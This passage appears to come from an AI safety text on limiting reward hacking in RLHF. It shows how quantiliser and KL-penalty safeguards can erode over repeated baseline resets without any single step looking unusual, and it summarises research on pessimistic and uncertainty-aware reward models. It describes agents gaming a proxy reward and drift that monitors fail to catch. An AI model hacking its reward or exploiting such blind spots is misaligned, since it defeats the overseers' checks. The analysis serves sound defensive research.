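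The quantilizer shows how fast. One round of quantilising at fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as under the baseline. If the result becomes the baseline for the next round, the second policy makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the first did. Writing D for the original baseline and Qₙ for the policy after n rounds,

*Qₙ(a) ≤ Qₙ₋₁(a)/q ≤ Qₙ₋₂(a)/q² ≤ … ≤ D(a)/qⁿ*

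Multiplying by the harm each action does and adding up gives

*expected harm after n rounds ≤ baseline's expected harm / qⁿ*

With q at 0.1, five rounds can multiply the original harm by up to 100,000. If the baseline causes a disaster once in a million decisions, the final policy may cause one in every ten. This worst case can happen whenever the disastrous actions have the highest proxy reward. If the proxy stays the same, each round keeps the top tenth of what the previous round kept, so five rounds have the same result as a single round at q = 0.00001. A designer who would never choose that setting directly can still reach it through five steps that each look moderate.

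KL limits can fail in ways that are even harder to notice. If each round doubles the probability of a one-in-a-million action and then resets the baseline to the new policy, the agent takes that action 52 per cent of the time after 19 rounds. No single round has a KL divergence above 0.16, and all 19 add up to only about 0.27, yet the final policy's divergence from the original baseline is about 6.5. A developer who looks only at the current penalty would see nothing unusual. Also measuring the distance from the original model would reveal the drift, and the developer could still use a moving baseline to keep training stable.

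Testing each new baseline before adopting it would help, but rare harm is hard to test for. If 10,000 trials produce no disaster, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. In the example with q at 0.1, the formula alone gives a tighter limit for the first two rounds (1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000), and the test gives a tighter one from the third. Restoring a limit of one in a million would take about three million disaster-free trials in conditions like those of real use. Without such tests, people have to trust every intermediate model, and therefore the proxy reward that shaped it, even though the baseline was meant to guard against that reward.

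### Making the reward cautious instead

A KL penalty discourages every answer that would be unusual for the baseline. A pessimistic reward model instead gives lower scores to answers when there is little evidence about how good they are. If that works, the agent can move any distance from the baseline.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, begin with an ordinary reward model trained on pairs of answers that people have compared. They then adjust it to minimise

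*(score of the best-looking answers − score of a reference policy's answers) + β × error in predicting people's choices*

The method finds the best-looking answers by taking the one that the current reward model scores highest in each batch, usually of 64. The first part of the formula pushes the scores of these answers down, while the second stops the model from contradicting the human comparisons. Suppose two reward models predict those comparisons equally well and both score the reference policy's answers at 5, but one scores a strange new answer at 9 and the other scores it at 2. The method favours the second model, so the agent no longer gains by giving the strange answer.

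The researchers trained small models with a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The table shows how often another language model rated the small models' summaries above those written by people.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

The pessimistic reward model worked better without the penalty, whereas the ordinary one was useless without it. The agent trained on the pessimistic reward without a penalty had a KL divergence of 114 from the reference policy, compared with 11.6 when the penalty applied. So there were good policies far from the baseline that the penalty had ruled out. But the best result with the pessimistic model was only 0.6 points above the ordinary method with a penalty, so the extra freedom gained very little on this task. The gain was larger on a second task, writing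 positive film reviews (98.3 against 91.8 per cent).

The method still depends partly on the baseline, because it compares scores with those of a reference policy and draws candidate answers from the same trained imitator. A hack that this imitator produces once in 10,000 answers would appear in fewer than 1 per cent of batches of 64, so there would rarely be a chance to lower its score. The guarantee that Xu and colleagues prove assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward, and it ensures results comparable only to those of policies that the human comparisons cover. It doesn't extend to a good plan unlike anything in the data, and the method may score such a plan too low.

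Pessimism only works if the reward model is unsure in the right places. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that an ordinary reward model gives a single number and no principled measure of its uncertainty. They argue that it should give a range of possible rewards with probabilities, which the designer can turn into a cautious score:

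*cautious reward = −β × log(average of exp(−r/β))*

The formula gives the plain average when β is very large and approaches the worst possibility as β approaches zero. Several earlier rules for combining scores from a group of reward models are special or approximate cases of it.

In the earlier three-plan example, the reward hack seemed to be worth 1 but was really worth −10. If the reward model assigns even a 1 per cent probability to −10, the hack's cautious reward at a β of 1 is about −5.4, and the agent stays with the usual plan, worth 0.5. If the model assigns all the probability to 1, the cautious reward is also 1 and the agent hacks. If the model also assigns a 1 per cent probability to −10 for the new and good plan, that plan's cautious reward drops to about −5.4 too, and the agent gives it up, as it would under a strict KL penalty.

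A designer who replaces the baseline with a pessimistic reward therefore has to rely on the reward model's uncertainty being high for the hack and low for the good plan. Reward models trained on the same comparisons may all assign low uncertainty to the same mistake. Asking people about the cases where uncertainty is high, as the pessimistic imitator does, could separate the two plans, but only if those people can recognise the good one.
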